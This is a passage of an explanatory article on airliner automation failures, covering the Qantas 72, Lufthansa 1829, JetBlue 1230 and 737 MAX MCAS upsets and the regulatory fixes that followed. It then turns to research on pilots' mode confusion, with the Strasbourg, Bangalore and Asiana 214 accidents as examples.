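Airbus's safety assessment listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was false data from two air data units at once, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. They knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen only a few on any one flight. The manufacturer of the air data units had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. Service experience also gave little warning. In 2006 the same unit had caused false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path.

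By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case. The ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and judged it acceptable, because the certification guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ for a failure classed as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could have been above the limit.

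Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any air data unit that showed signs of this fault. It then redesigned the algorithm, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second memory and now rejects a unit whose angle readings keep oscillating. The ATSB also advised designers of safety-critical systems to consider how different input values affect each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes. In this accident, the flaw was in the filter's transition from stored to current data.

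### Lufthansa 1829: two sensors that agreed

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 109 people took off from Bilbao in rain. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 19,500 feet in air at −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze, according to an interim report by BFU (2015), the German accident investigation bureau. Sensor 1 stayed at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 4.6, while the third sensor still read correctly.

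Both readings were probably correct when the sensors froze, so there was no spike or impossible value for a filter to catch. They became dangerous as the aircraft accelerated, because the A321's high angle-of-attack protection starts at an angle that falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. At Mach 0.675 this threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, and the computed angle was 0.3 degrees above it. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed display and disconnected the autopilot, and the protection immediately lowered the nose.

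#### Why pulling back might not have been enough

While this protection is active, the sidestick's position sets a target angle of attack. The target is the threshold when the stick is released and a higher maximum when it is pulled fully back. That maximum was 5.8 degrees when the protection took effect. With the stick released, the computer lowers the nose until the measured angle falls to the threshold. If the sensor is frozen, the measured angle doesn't change as the nose drops, so the computer keeps commanding the nose down.

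Pulling back raises the target and can stop the descent. But the maximum target falls as the Mach number rises. If it fell below the frozen reading, the nose would keep going down even with the stick pulled fully back. In a notice to airlines on 8 December 2014, Airbus said that in the worst case, with two or three sensors blocked at the same angle, a pilot might be unable to stop the nose-down movement even with full back-stick. The next day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive that made Airbus's new crew procedure mandatory.

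The Lufthansa crew still had enough control to recover. The co-pilot gradually pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees up to 3.5 degrees down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the height loss as about 4,000 feet.

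About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected air data unit 3, the only one with a correct angle, because it differed too much from the other two. The comparison should have exposed the fault in those two instead. The rejection did not start the descent, since the computers normally used only units 1 and 2 for their calculations. Using the median of the three angles would not have helped much either. The true angle was below both frozen readings, so the median would have been 4.2 degrees, right at the threshold.

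#### How the crew recovered

The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The autopilot would not engage, and the crew found no procedure for the situation in their handbook. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground, who could see the readings from all three sensors.

The technicians also suspected the wrong unit at first. An onboard fault message pointed to sensor 3, and they suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, which changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring that unit. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and five minutes later they suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59, almost an hour after the descent. This left the flight-control computers with only one unit, and they reverted to a mode without high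 angle-of-attack protection. The captain no longer had to hold the stick back, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely in Munich.

Switching off unit 2 worked because it left the computers with too few sources to keep the protection active. The computers still did not have a correct angle, because the remaining unit also had a frozen sensor. In Airbus's emergency procedure, crews use the same method by switching off two of the three air data units.

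#### How rare was it?

An examination at the manufacturer found no dirt, damage or defect that explained why the sensors had frozen. All three sensors were the same model and had flown through the same rain and cold, so a shared cause is likely even though one kept moving. The US Department of Transportation later required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and to inspect others and test their heating.

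Airbus had calculated, for the A330 and A340, that the probability of two units giving false angles at once was below one in a billion per flight hour. The calculation used failure analyses from the manufacturers of the air data units. In the A320 family, which includes the A321, two sensors froze together at Perpignan in 2008 and again on the Lufthansa flight six years later. At a rate of one event per billion flight hours, two events would be expected in two billion hours, which would take a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, about 90 years. The original figure may well have been right for unrelated faults inside the units, but such an analysis is unlikely to account for a careless rinse or for rain that freezes in two sensors at once.

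### JetBlue 1230: corruption inside the computer

In a more recent upset, the suspected fault was in a flight-control computer, not a sensor. On 30 October 2025 JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the aircraft's pitch and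 roll, was handing over to another.

Airbus concluded that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, according to the Airbus alert quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. For about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, airlines only had to restore the previous software version, according to industry sources in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported that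 American Airlines expected this to take about two hours on many of its aircraft.

#### Why software matters when radiation strikes

A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026) describes the usual defenses in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits but does not protect the processor's registers and cache. Aircraft designers therefore rely mainly on separate channels that perform the same calculation and vote on the result, as they do with sensors.

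Software can apply the same idea within one computer. The Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which Daniels helped write, stored three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from another. The inverted copy also helps detect some errors that affect all three copies. If a fault set them all to zero, for example, the inverted copy would no longer be the inverse of the other two.

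These methods protect a value only where the computer has another copy to compare it with. Three good sensors do not help if a bit flips after the vote and nothing checks the result. This would explain how a software update could make unchanged hardware more vulnerable. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not check, and that the software did not keep enough copies of critical data. Daniels presents this as a guess, because Airbus had released no further details by May 2026.

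#### What remains uncertain

The NTSB Reports text describes the ELAC software design only as "a possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and the investigation was still open. Investigators removed other components from the aircraft and sent them to their manufacturers for testing. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which developed the computer, alleging that the airline already knew of a recurring problem with the ELACs. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, experts disagree about whether the root cause was radiation or the switch between computers. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data could make one computer fail and another take over.

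Direct evidence of a particle strike is hard to get because a flipped bit may leave no permanent damage. The ATSB found other explanations for the faulty air data unit on Qantas 72 unlikely, but it had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike. The case for withdrawing L104 is stronger than the case that radiation caused the JetBlue upset, because withdrawal is justified by the software weakness Airbus found, whatever caused the upset.

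## What went wrong with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, and what was changed?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX used only one angle-of-attack sensor, although the Qantas and Lufthansa aircraft each had three. It could push the nose down repeatedly while that sensor read too high. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. The Lion Air pilots had little chance of working out what was moving their controls, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

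### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 generation, the NG, and mounted them higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, so Boeing added MCAS to make it feel heavier. The MAX would not meet those rules without MCAS or a comparable system, according to the review the US aviation regulator published when it lifted the aircraft's grounding (FAA, 2020).

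MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. When pilots pull the column, they move only the elevators, hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge. To avoid pulling or pushing constantly, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer, normally with electric switches on the control wheel but also by turning a separate trim wheel by hand. Because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, enough nose-down trim can force the nose down even when a pilot pulls the column all the way back.

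The original logic worked like this:

1. MCAS could act only in manual flight with the flaps fully up.
2. If the angle of attack from its one sensor exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The total depended on speed and angle, up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
3. A pilot could interrupt the movement with the electric trim switches.
4. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset. If the angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again by a full new amount, wherever the stabilizer was by then.

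Resetting MCAS after the pilot retrims is reasonable if the angle-of-attack sensor is right. A high angle of attack then lasts only as long as the turn or the approach to a stall, and a pilot who retrims partway through still needs the column to feel heavy. But if the sensor always reads high, MCAS activates again after every correction by the pilot. Pulling the column back didn't stop MCAS either. A switch in the column normally blocks automatic trim that opposes the pilot's pull, but MCAS bypassed that switch because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

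### Lion Air 610

The left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and it read 21 degrees too high. The engineer who installed it in Denpasar the day before the accident had no test fixture, used an alternative method and did not record the readings, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators. That night another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the same fault. They stopped the repeated trimming with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and landed safely. They reported some malfunctions afterwards, but not the stall warning or their use of the switches.

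| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:20:35 | The stick shaker on the left column starts as the nose wheel lifts |
| 23:22:33 | The flaps reach fully up; automatic trim moves the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds |
| 23:22:41 | The captain orders the flaps out again and then trims nose-up |
| 23:25:27 | The flaps are fully up again, and MCAS starts |
| to 23:30:42 | MCAS activates 21 times; the crew keep the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units |
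| 23:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 23:31:00 to 23:31:46 | MCAS activates four more times; the stabilizer goes from 5.4 to 0.3 units |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS activates again; the flight data recording ends a second later |

MCAS activated 26 times in the last six and a half minutes, while the crew made about 30 nose-up inputs. The burst of automatic trim at 23:22:33 was almost certainly a 27th activation, because it began just as the flaps came up and moved the stabilizer nearly as far as a full MCAS activation would.

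MCAS operated only when the flaps were up, but the crew had no way to know this. When they extended the flaps, MCAS stopped for more than two and a half minutes. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS began trimming again. The voice recording contains no discussion of flap position. Retracting the flaps was an indirect mode change into a mode that the pilots' manuals did not describe.

The captain kept countering the nose-down trim until he handed control to the first officer. Based on the durations in KNKT's history of the flight, the first 21 MCAS activations added up to roughly 95 seconds of nose-down trim, and the crew applied about two minutes of nose-up trim. From 23:31:00, there were about 24 seconds of nose-down trim and 10 seconds of nose-up trim. The history records no explanation of the trim problem at the handover. The first officer trimmed mostly in bursts of one or two seconds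 and tried to hold the nose up with the column, pulling with a force of 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) near the end.

### Ethiopian 302

Before the second accident, the FAA had issued an order on 7 November 2018 requiring airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning a stabilizer that moves without a command. The Ethiopian crew carried out the procedure's central step, using the cutout switches, but still lost the aircraft. This timeline is from the Ethiopian investigators' report, EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022).

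| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading begins a jump to 74.5 degrees, while the right one peaks at 15.3; the left stick shaker starts |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the third attempt and stays on for about half a minute |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up, MCAS activates for 9 seconds; the stabilizer goes from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds |
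| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates a second time; from 05:40:28 the captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds |
| about 05:40:38 | The crew use the cutout switches, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the motor is off |
| 05:41:21 | The speed passes the 340-knot limit |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says that it is not working |
| about 05:43:11 | With the switches back on, the crew make two short nose-up inputs |
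| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates a fourth time, for 5 seconds; the stabilizer goes from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end, with the nose more than 40 degrees down and the speed at 500 knots |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. When the crew used them, the stabilizer was more than three units nose-down of its take-off setting, and they had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. They could then trim only with the hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed increases. The FAA later added a note to the checklist saying that slowing down makes manual trim easier.

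The same sensor also contributed to the high speed. The aircraft uses angle of attack to correct its airspeed readings, so the left and right readings diverged. The flight management computer detected the difference and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, and thrust stayed near its take-off setting for most of the flight. The only sign of this was that the flight mode annunciator still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". During the autopilot's half-minute of control, the false angle also produced a minimum speed higher than the aircraft's indicated speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate.

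Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The official probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, is repeated MCAS inputs and the system's "unrecoverable" activation. The US investigators at the NTSB contested the report within days. The French investigators accept the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance in the 76 seconds between the breaking of the sensor vane and the first MCAS activation, when the pilots had a stall warning and conflicting airspeeds but no trim problem yet (BEA, 2023). That request seems fair, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. "Unrecoverable" is also too strong, given that the crew from Denpasar recovered. But the Ethiopian first officer had only 361 flying hours in total, and a design has to be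 safe with the crews that airlines employ.

### The three-second assumption

During certification, Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing based this on FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer only about 0.8 degrees in that time, a third of its maximum, and a pilot could easily correct that.

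The pilots' first responses were slower than assumed: the Lion Air crew began to trim about 11 seconds after the first automatic movement started, and the Ethiopian captain after 14. But slowness explains only part of the failure. From the second activation onward, the Lion Air captain usually responded within three to six seconds, close to the assumed figure, and each response reset MCAS. A three-second response is enough for a fault that ends when the pilot corrects it, but with MCAS, pilots could have to make the same correction about every 15 seconds for the rest of the flight.

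The assumption also fits a fault that appears on its own and is easy to recognize, but here one bad sensor produced several apparent faults. Within 40 seconds of the stick shaker starting, the Lion Air crew also had a take-off configuration warning, a brake light, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Later an automatic voice called "AIR SPEED LOW" while the right-hand display showed 318 knots. The captain treated it as an airspeed problem, which was sensible on that evidence, and asked for the memorized steps at 23:21:37. The first officer did not find the right checklist page until 23:25:17, and MCAS resumed ten seconds later. On the Ethiopian flight, the stick shaker warned that the aircraft was too slow while another alarm indicated that it was too fast.

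The "AOA DISAGREE" message, which could have pointed to the source of the problem, was meant to appear on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. It worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

MCAS also did not look much like a runaway stabilizer. Both the NG and the MAX have a speed trim system that moves the stabilizer automatically in manual flight, so pilots are used to seeing some movement they did not command. MCAS also stopped whenever a pilot trimmed. The revised checklist covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement.

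After the first accident, the FAA concluded from the aircraft's previous flight, on which the crew had used the cutout switches, that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the fault and handle it with existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for this, particularly since the next crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed. By March 2019, two of the three crews in these reports had crashed. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and found that the assumptions about pilots' responses were incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly.

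### What the FAA required

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Its review lists seven safety items, each with a remedy:

| Safety item | Remedy |
|---|---|
| 1. One false sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| 2. A pilot's trim input reset MCAS, so it could repeat | One activation per high-angle event |
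| 3. Repeated movements could exceed what the elevators could counter | A limit that leaves pilots enough elevator to control pitch with the column alone |
| 4. Crews could not manage the trim and the other effects together | Eight new or revised procedures, and special training for all pilots |
| 5. "AOA DISAGREE" depended on an optional gauge | The message works on every MAX |
| 6. A rare computer fault could also drive the stabilizer | The two flight-control computers check each other's trim commands |
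| 7. A miscalibrated sensor passed through repair and installation | An independent check after repair, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before its return to service |

For items 4 and 6, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure, so the safety case for the stabilizer no longer relies on the three-second assumption. The changes still include training, but the aircraft should remain controllable if the crew are slow.

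The new logic handles the angle of attack in several stages:

1. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer switches off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight.
2. Otherwise it takes the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result.
3. MCAS activates only if this angle rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight.
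4. MCAS pauses while a pilot trims. It may then continue, but the total nose-down movement for one event cannot exceed the original allowance of at most 2.5 degrees.
5. When the angle falls again, MCAS moves the stabilizer back, allowing for any trimming the pilot did in the meantime.

The median in step 2 is a neat way to get a third vote without a third sensor. If $L$ and $R$ are the two readings and $m$ is the result, then

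$$m_{\text{new}} = \text{median}(L, R, m_{\text{old}}).$$

The result can rise only to the lower of the two readings and fall only to the higher one. A single vane that oscillates within the 5.5-degree limit therefore can't make the result oscillate too.

Several of these changes would each have stopped the accident sequences on its own. The sensors differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 49 to 59 degrees for most of the Ethiopian flight, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS on both. The faulty sensor on the Ethiopian flight was also reading far too high before the flaps came up, so it would never have crossed the threshold in the way step 3 requires.

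The comparison can't detect a common-cause failure that makes both sensors wrong by a similar amount. It also offers no protection once the air data computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, because MCAS then keeps working on the other one alone. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. If one did occur, it could trigger only a single activation. The limits on movement matter most in these cases because they work even when an error in the estimate goes undetected.

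### Are two sensors enough?

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019) explains that a computer can switch off a function when the two sensors it uses disagree, but can keep it running only with a third sensor. Two sensors are therefore enough only if the aircraft can do without the function. It can do without MCAS, which matters only in conditions that airliners rarely enter, but airspeed, altitude and stall warnings are harder to give up.

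According to AirInsight, Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had reported flaws in the MAX, objected that even after the FAA's changes, the air data, stall warning and display systems would all still respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, as some had on the accident flights. He wanted a third sensor and either an airspeed calculated from other data or an angle of attack derived from inertial measurements, as on the Boeing 787. I think the Ethiopian timeline supports his factual point. With the new software alone, MCAS would have stayed off, but the crew would still have had the false stall warning, the conflicting airspeeds and an autopilot that lowered the nose to reach a false minimum speed.

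EASA asked Boeing to consider a third sensor. Boeing studied the idea and declined, and EASA agreed that adding one to the 737's old architecture, with its separate left and right systems, would take significant engineering effort. FlightGlobal reports that EASA found no formal requirement for a third sensor and judged the revised aircraft acceptably safe. In return, Boeing committed to developing a further improvement within two years, first for the MAX 10, the largest version, and then for the rest of the fleet.

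### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

According to Informa Markets, Boeing had committed itself to a "synthetic" sensor that would draw angle-of-attack data from different sources. The system in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) works differently. It keeps the two vanes, and Boeing's description includes no third angle, measured or calculated. The extra information comes from knowing how a healthy vane behaves at particular moments. Five software monitors check each vane against that behavior, and Boeing describes three of the patterns they use:

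- as the aircraft lifts off, a vane should swing briefly to a high value;
- once the aircraft has enough speed, the vane should settle near zero;
- a vane that has hit a bird may swing to a very high value and lose the current in its anti-ice heater.

If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, so the error does not spread to the airspeed and altitude data or the flight controls. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" and which side has failed. The software can identify a faulty vane when the two disagree because it checks each vane's readings against physics instead of against the other vane's.

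Both accident faults resemble these patterns. A vane with a 21-degree error would not have settled near zero after take-off. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading jumped to 74.5 degrees and an anti-ice caution came on about four seconds after the trouble began. The crew traced that caution to the left vane only four minutes later, less than a minute before the crash.

Boeing's engineers also searched several million 737 flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past failure of an angle-of-attack sensor. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they can catch new ones. Boeing gives no rate of false alarms. None of the three published patterns clearly covers a vane that works normally through take-off and then freezes at a plausible angle, as two did on Lufthansa 1829, though the other two monitors may cover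 this. If the software misses a fault, pilots will have a switch to silence a false stick shaker, as Canada's regulator had demanded.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, as CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports. It is the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, a 2020 US law passed in response to the accidents. The act requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to evaluate human factors, meaning how people are likely to perceive and respond to the system. EASA had found a "significant lack of consideration" of human factors in Boeing's process for assessing cascading failures, according to FlightGlobal, although EASA's simulator tests revealed no unsafe condition.

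The approval also requires the enhanced angle-of-attack and alerting protections on any 737 newly certificated from October 2027, and on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The changes include a system that deals with false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, and some of them could fly without these changes until almost nine years after the FAA lifted the grounding.

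## Why do operators lose track of the automation's mode?

In most cases of mode confusion, the manual describes the mode, the crew have trained with it, and a display in front of them shows its name, but they still believe the automation is doing something else. The Lion Air pilots, by contrast, could not keep track of MCAS because their manuals did not mention it.

### From typing mistakes to automation that changes its own mode

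The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors in 1981, in a classification of the slips people make in everyday actions. Sarter and Woods (1993) write in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that the early research dealt mostly with word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until the user presses a key. A mode error on such a device is always a wrong action. The user sets the pace and can usually see the error's effect quickly and undo it.

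Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots in the early 1990s, argued that this idea was too narrow for automation that keeps working between commands. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route, may change mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. The pilot's error may then be failing to step in rather than taking a wrong action. A wrong setting may also take longer to have a visible effect, because a pilot can program the system before take-off to fly almost to the destination runway.

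Sarter and Woods use the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Anticipation matters because a pilot who reads the current mode correctly can still be surprised when the automation switches to another.

### What makes modes hard to track

Operators lose track of the mode partly because there are so many. Sarter and Woods found at least five ways to change altitude with one airliner's automation. Pilots have to know how each one flies the aircraft, when to use it, and how to switch smoothly to another. Designers offer so many because airlines want different functions and the most efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances. Pilots with little experience of these cockpits tended to use one mode for almost everything, even when another would have worked better.

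The modes also interact. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) studied the software that decides which steering modes are active. Their example had five main modes for horizontal flight and six for vertical flight, which allows up to 30 pairs, though the software's rules exclude some. Other modes may be armed at the same time. Pilots never directly select Roll, the default horizontal mode, which becomes active when another mode ends. The researchers started with a list of 19 ways to enter Roll, and automated analysis found two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but if people who knew the specification overlooked them, pilots probably will too.

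#### A mode change as a side effect

An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after entering a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In this mode the engines go to idle and the automation controls speed with the nose, descending as fast as it must to keep the selected speed. A pilot could enter it in at least three ways:

- by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob;
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called EXPEDITE;
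- by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was capturing the previous one, a phase that began within 200 feet of the target.

In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot entered the mode by the third route, unaware that the aircraft was already within 200 feet of the old target. Slightly earlier, the same turn of the knob would have changed only the target. The crew discovered the mode about 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

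#### Why pilots miss the display

Pilots look at the flight mode annunciator when they expect a change rather than continuously, which is enough for most of a flight. But a pilot who doesn't know that an input can change the mode has no particular reason to look, and so may miss the change. Older cockpits offered other clues, such as moving throttle levers and changes in engine noise, but some newer designs have reduced or removed them.

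In a later review of this research, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than the displays. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where they expected it to level off. At cruising altitude, they often still have time to correct the problem, but near the ground they may not.

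#### Rules of thumb that almost always work

People who use a complicated machine rely on a simplified idea of how it works. A rule such as "the autothrottle controls the speed" is right on nearly every flight, so a pilot may fly for years without meeting a case in which it fails. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study entered a new target but did not activate a mode to pursue it. A human colleague would have understood what they wanted, but the aircraft did not respond, which surprised them.

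Training only partly corrects this. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they teach a set of basic modes and leave pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots can also fail to use what they know in time, as did a few in the simulator study who correctly described the modes only after the flight.

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has a gap, and feedback is weak. Timing makes this worse, because pilots most often need to reprogram the automation or switch modes during an emergency or a late change of plan, when they also have more to monitor, discuss and decide.

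### Design features that invite confusion

In 1997 Leveson and colleagues turned findings like these into a list of six design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, later applied the list to a flight management system modelled on the MD-11 airliner's. They made up much of the detail, so their examples illustrate the features but are not evidence about the real aircraft. The table takes three examples from their model and the others from real aircraft.

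| Design feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same display shows either a descent rate or a descent angle, depending on the mode |
| Inconsistent behavior | If the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast, an "ADD DRAG" message means that the pilot must use the speed brakes; if it is more than 5 knots too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appears but the pilot need not act, because the system adds thrust at 10 knots too slow |
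| Indirect mode change | The system interrupts a descent by itself because the aircraft is too fast |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The annunciator does not change when the system interrupts the descent |
| Limits on the operator's authority | At Warsaw in 1993, the A320's pilots could not deploy the ground spoilers while the computers treated the aircraft as airborne |
| Unintended side effect | At Bangalore, selecting a new altitude also changed the mode |

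The interrupted descent combines two of these features. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards an altitude below which a speed limit applies. If it is still above the limit 750 feet above that altitude, the system displays a speed-limit message, replaces the target altitude and levels the aircraft off. Once the speed is 3 knots below the limit, the system clears the message and resumes the descent. The pilot sees a message about speed, but the annunciator looks the same throughout. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest alerting the pilot when the descent stops and when it resumes, which would make the mode change easier to notice, although the mode would still change by itself.

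These features don't always make a design bad. Pilots want the aircraft to level off automatically at a selected altitude, for example, even though this is also an indirect mode change. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore leave it to human factors specialists to judge whether each case they find is a real problem.

### Strasbourg, 1992: a rate or an angle?

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountainside about 10 nautical miles from Strasbourg airport, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach had no radio beam to guide the aircraft down, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. They had planned a 3.3-degree descent, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute.

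The autopilot's control panel used the same knob and display for descent angle, in degrees, and descent rate, in hundreds of feet per minute, depending on the setting. The planned angle would have appeared as "-3.3" and the actual rate as "-33".

For a ground speed of $v$ knots and a descent angle $\gamma$, the rate in feet per minute is

$$R = 101.3\,v\tan\gamma.$$

At 150 knots, for example, a 3.3-degree path requires about 880 feet per minute. A rate of 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times that and gives a path of about 12 degrees.

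The crew probably entered "33" believing that the panel was set to angles. The button that switched between angle and rate also switched the horizontal reference between track and heading. Air traffic control had been giving the crew headings to fly, so they had good reason to use the heading setting, in which the vertical number was a rate. If they then forgot to press the button, entering "33" would have produced exactly this descent.

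The French commission of inquiry could not prove this, because both pilots died and flight recorders don't record what pilots believe. The matching digits make a random wrong number unlikely, but a pilot could have known that the panel was set to rates and still dialled the familiar digits out of habit. Either way, the error was hard to see because the settings for a normal descent and a dangerous one differed on the display only by a decimal point. Sarter and Woods give the example of 2.5 degrees and 2,500 feet per minute, which sound very different when spoken but look almost the same on the display. Airbus later changed the display to show descent rates with four digits.

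### Asiana 214, 2013: an autothrottle that did not hold speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. It was a clear day, and the crew were making a visual approach. According to the NTSB's final report, they lost automatic speed control in these steps:

1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change.
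2. This mode flies towards the altitude selected on the control panel. The crew had already selected 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that. It therefore began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This changed the autothrottle's mode to HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.
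4. The pilot lowered the nose and continued the descent by hand. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

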